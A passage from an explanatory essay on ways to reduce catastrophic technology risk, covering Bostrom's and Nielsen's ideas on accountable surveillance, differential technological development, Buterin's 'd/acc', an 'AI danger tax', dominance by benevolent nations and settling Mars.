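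He is encouraged by how badly governments designed surveillance in the past, because it leaves some obvious improvements to make. Most systems had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely divided the work among people with different motives. He also points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet companies like Apple seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals.

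That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Apple cannot imprison people and has to obey the courts. Nielsen also says surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which is hard to reconcile with his hope for more competition. The hardest problem may be making the guarantees last. Bostrom quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. The officials might follow the law scrupulously for many years, but the cameras would still be there when worse people took over. Nielsen has not yet proposed a design that would prevent this.

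### Protective technology first

Governments could also try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom calls *differential technological development*. This could help even if people will eventually invent everything they can. If a weapon arrived in 2050 and the defence against it in 2060, and each year in between carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. Delaying the weapon by five years and getting the defence four years sooner would leave one dangerous year and a 2 per cent risk.

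Bostrom's examples of protective technologies include air filters, better monitoring of disease outbreaks and ways of detecting secret weapons programmes. He would hesitate to speed up the development of machines that make DNA. But if no adequate defence is possible, changing the order in which technologies arrive only postpones the danger.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports a similar programme that he calls "d/acc". The "d" stands mainly for defence and decentralisation, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants faster progress on technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power over them, which would avoid much of what people fear about Bostrom's remedies. Nielsen says that Buterin puts more emphasis than Bostrom on making protective work profitable, but that neither has worked out how to do it.

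Companies supply too little safety because it benefits everyone, which is the same problem Manheim describes for resilience. Nielsen likes the idea of new financial instruments that would reward people for providing safety. He also suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, including an "AI danger tax" that might resemble a carbon tax. Harm that has already happened is easier to tax than a disaster that may never come, and he says this needs much more thorough analysis.

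### Keeping benevolent countries ahead

Cowen told Patel that the best strategy so far has been for "relatively benevolent nations" to become dominant. He wants the United States, Britain and some others to lead in AI, though he concedes that the strategy may not work forever. Bostrom allows for the same solution, saying that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency could in theory provide the necessary governance.

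Cowen would prefer American leadership to Chinese or Russian, but he acknowledges its drawbacks. He calls himself a fairly patriotic American but says he is fully aware of his government's long history of killing and enslaving people. He worries that power corrupts and that leading in AI could make the American government worse. He says the final outcome depends on how a government behaves at its worst, even if it is good on average. If a dominant country had a 5 per cent chance in each decade of falling under a dangerous government, the chance of this happening at least once in 800 years would be 98 per cent.

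This strategy could discourage wars between states and help enforce treaties. It would do much less about a bomb that anyone could buy for $50,000, because a dominant country would still have to find the buyers, including those among its own citizens.

### Settling other planets

Nielsen told Cowen that establishing a civilisation beyond Earth is "utterly crucial", though very hard for economic reasons. Settlement would insure against collapse on Earth. If civilisation on Earth had a one-in-eight chance of collapsing in the next century, and an independent civilisation on Mars had the same chance, the chance of both collapsing would be one in 64.

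The Martian civilisation would have to be independent, though, because a colony that relied on Earth for spare parts would probably fail if Earth did. Nielsen imagines about a million people, and even then he doesn't expect them to be completely self-sufficient. He says that Martian soil is terrible for people, that the low gravity is probably bad for them, and that some other problems won't be known until someone goes. Cowen pointed out that robots could do whatever was economically useful on Mars, so nobody would have much reason to send people.

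Settlement would also not protect the people left on Earth. If cheap weapons killed 1.2 billion of them, a thriving colony on Mars might ensure that humanity survived, but the devastation Bostrom describes would still have happened.
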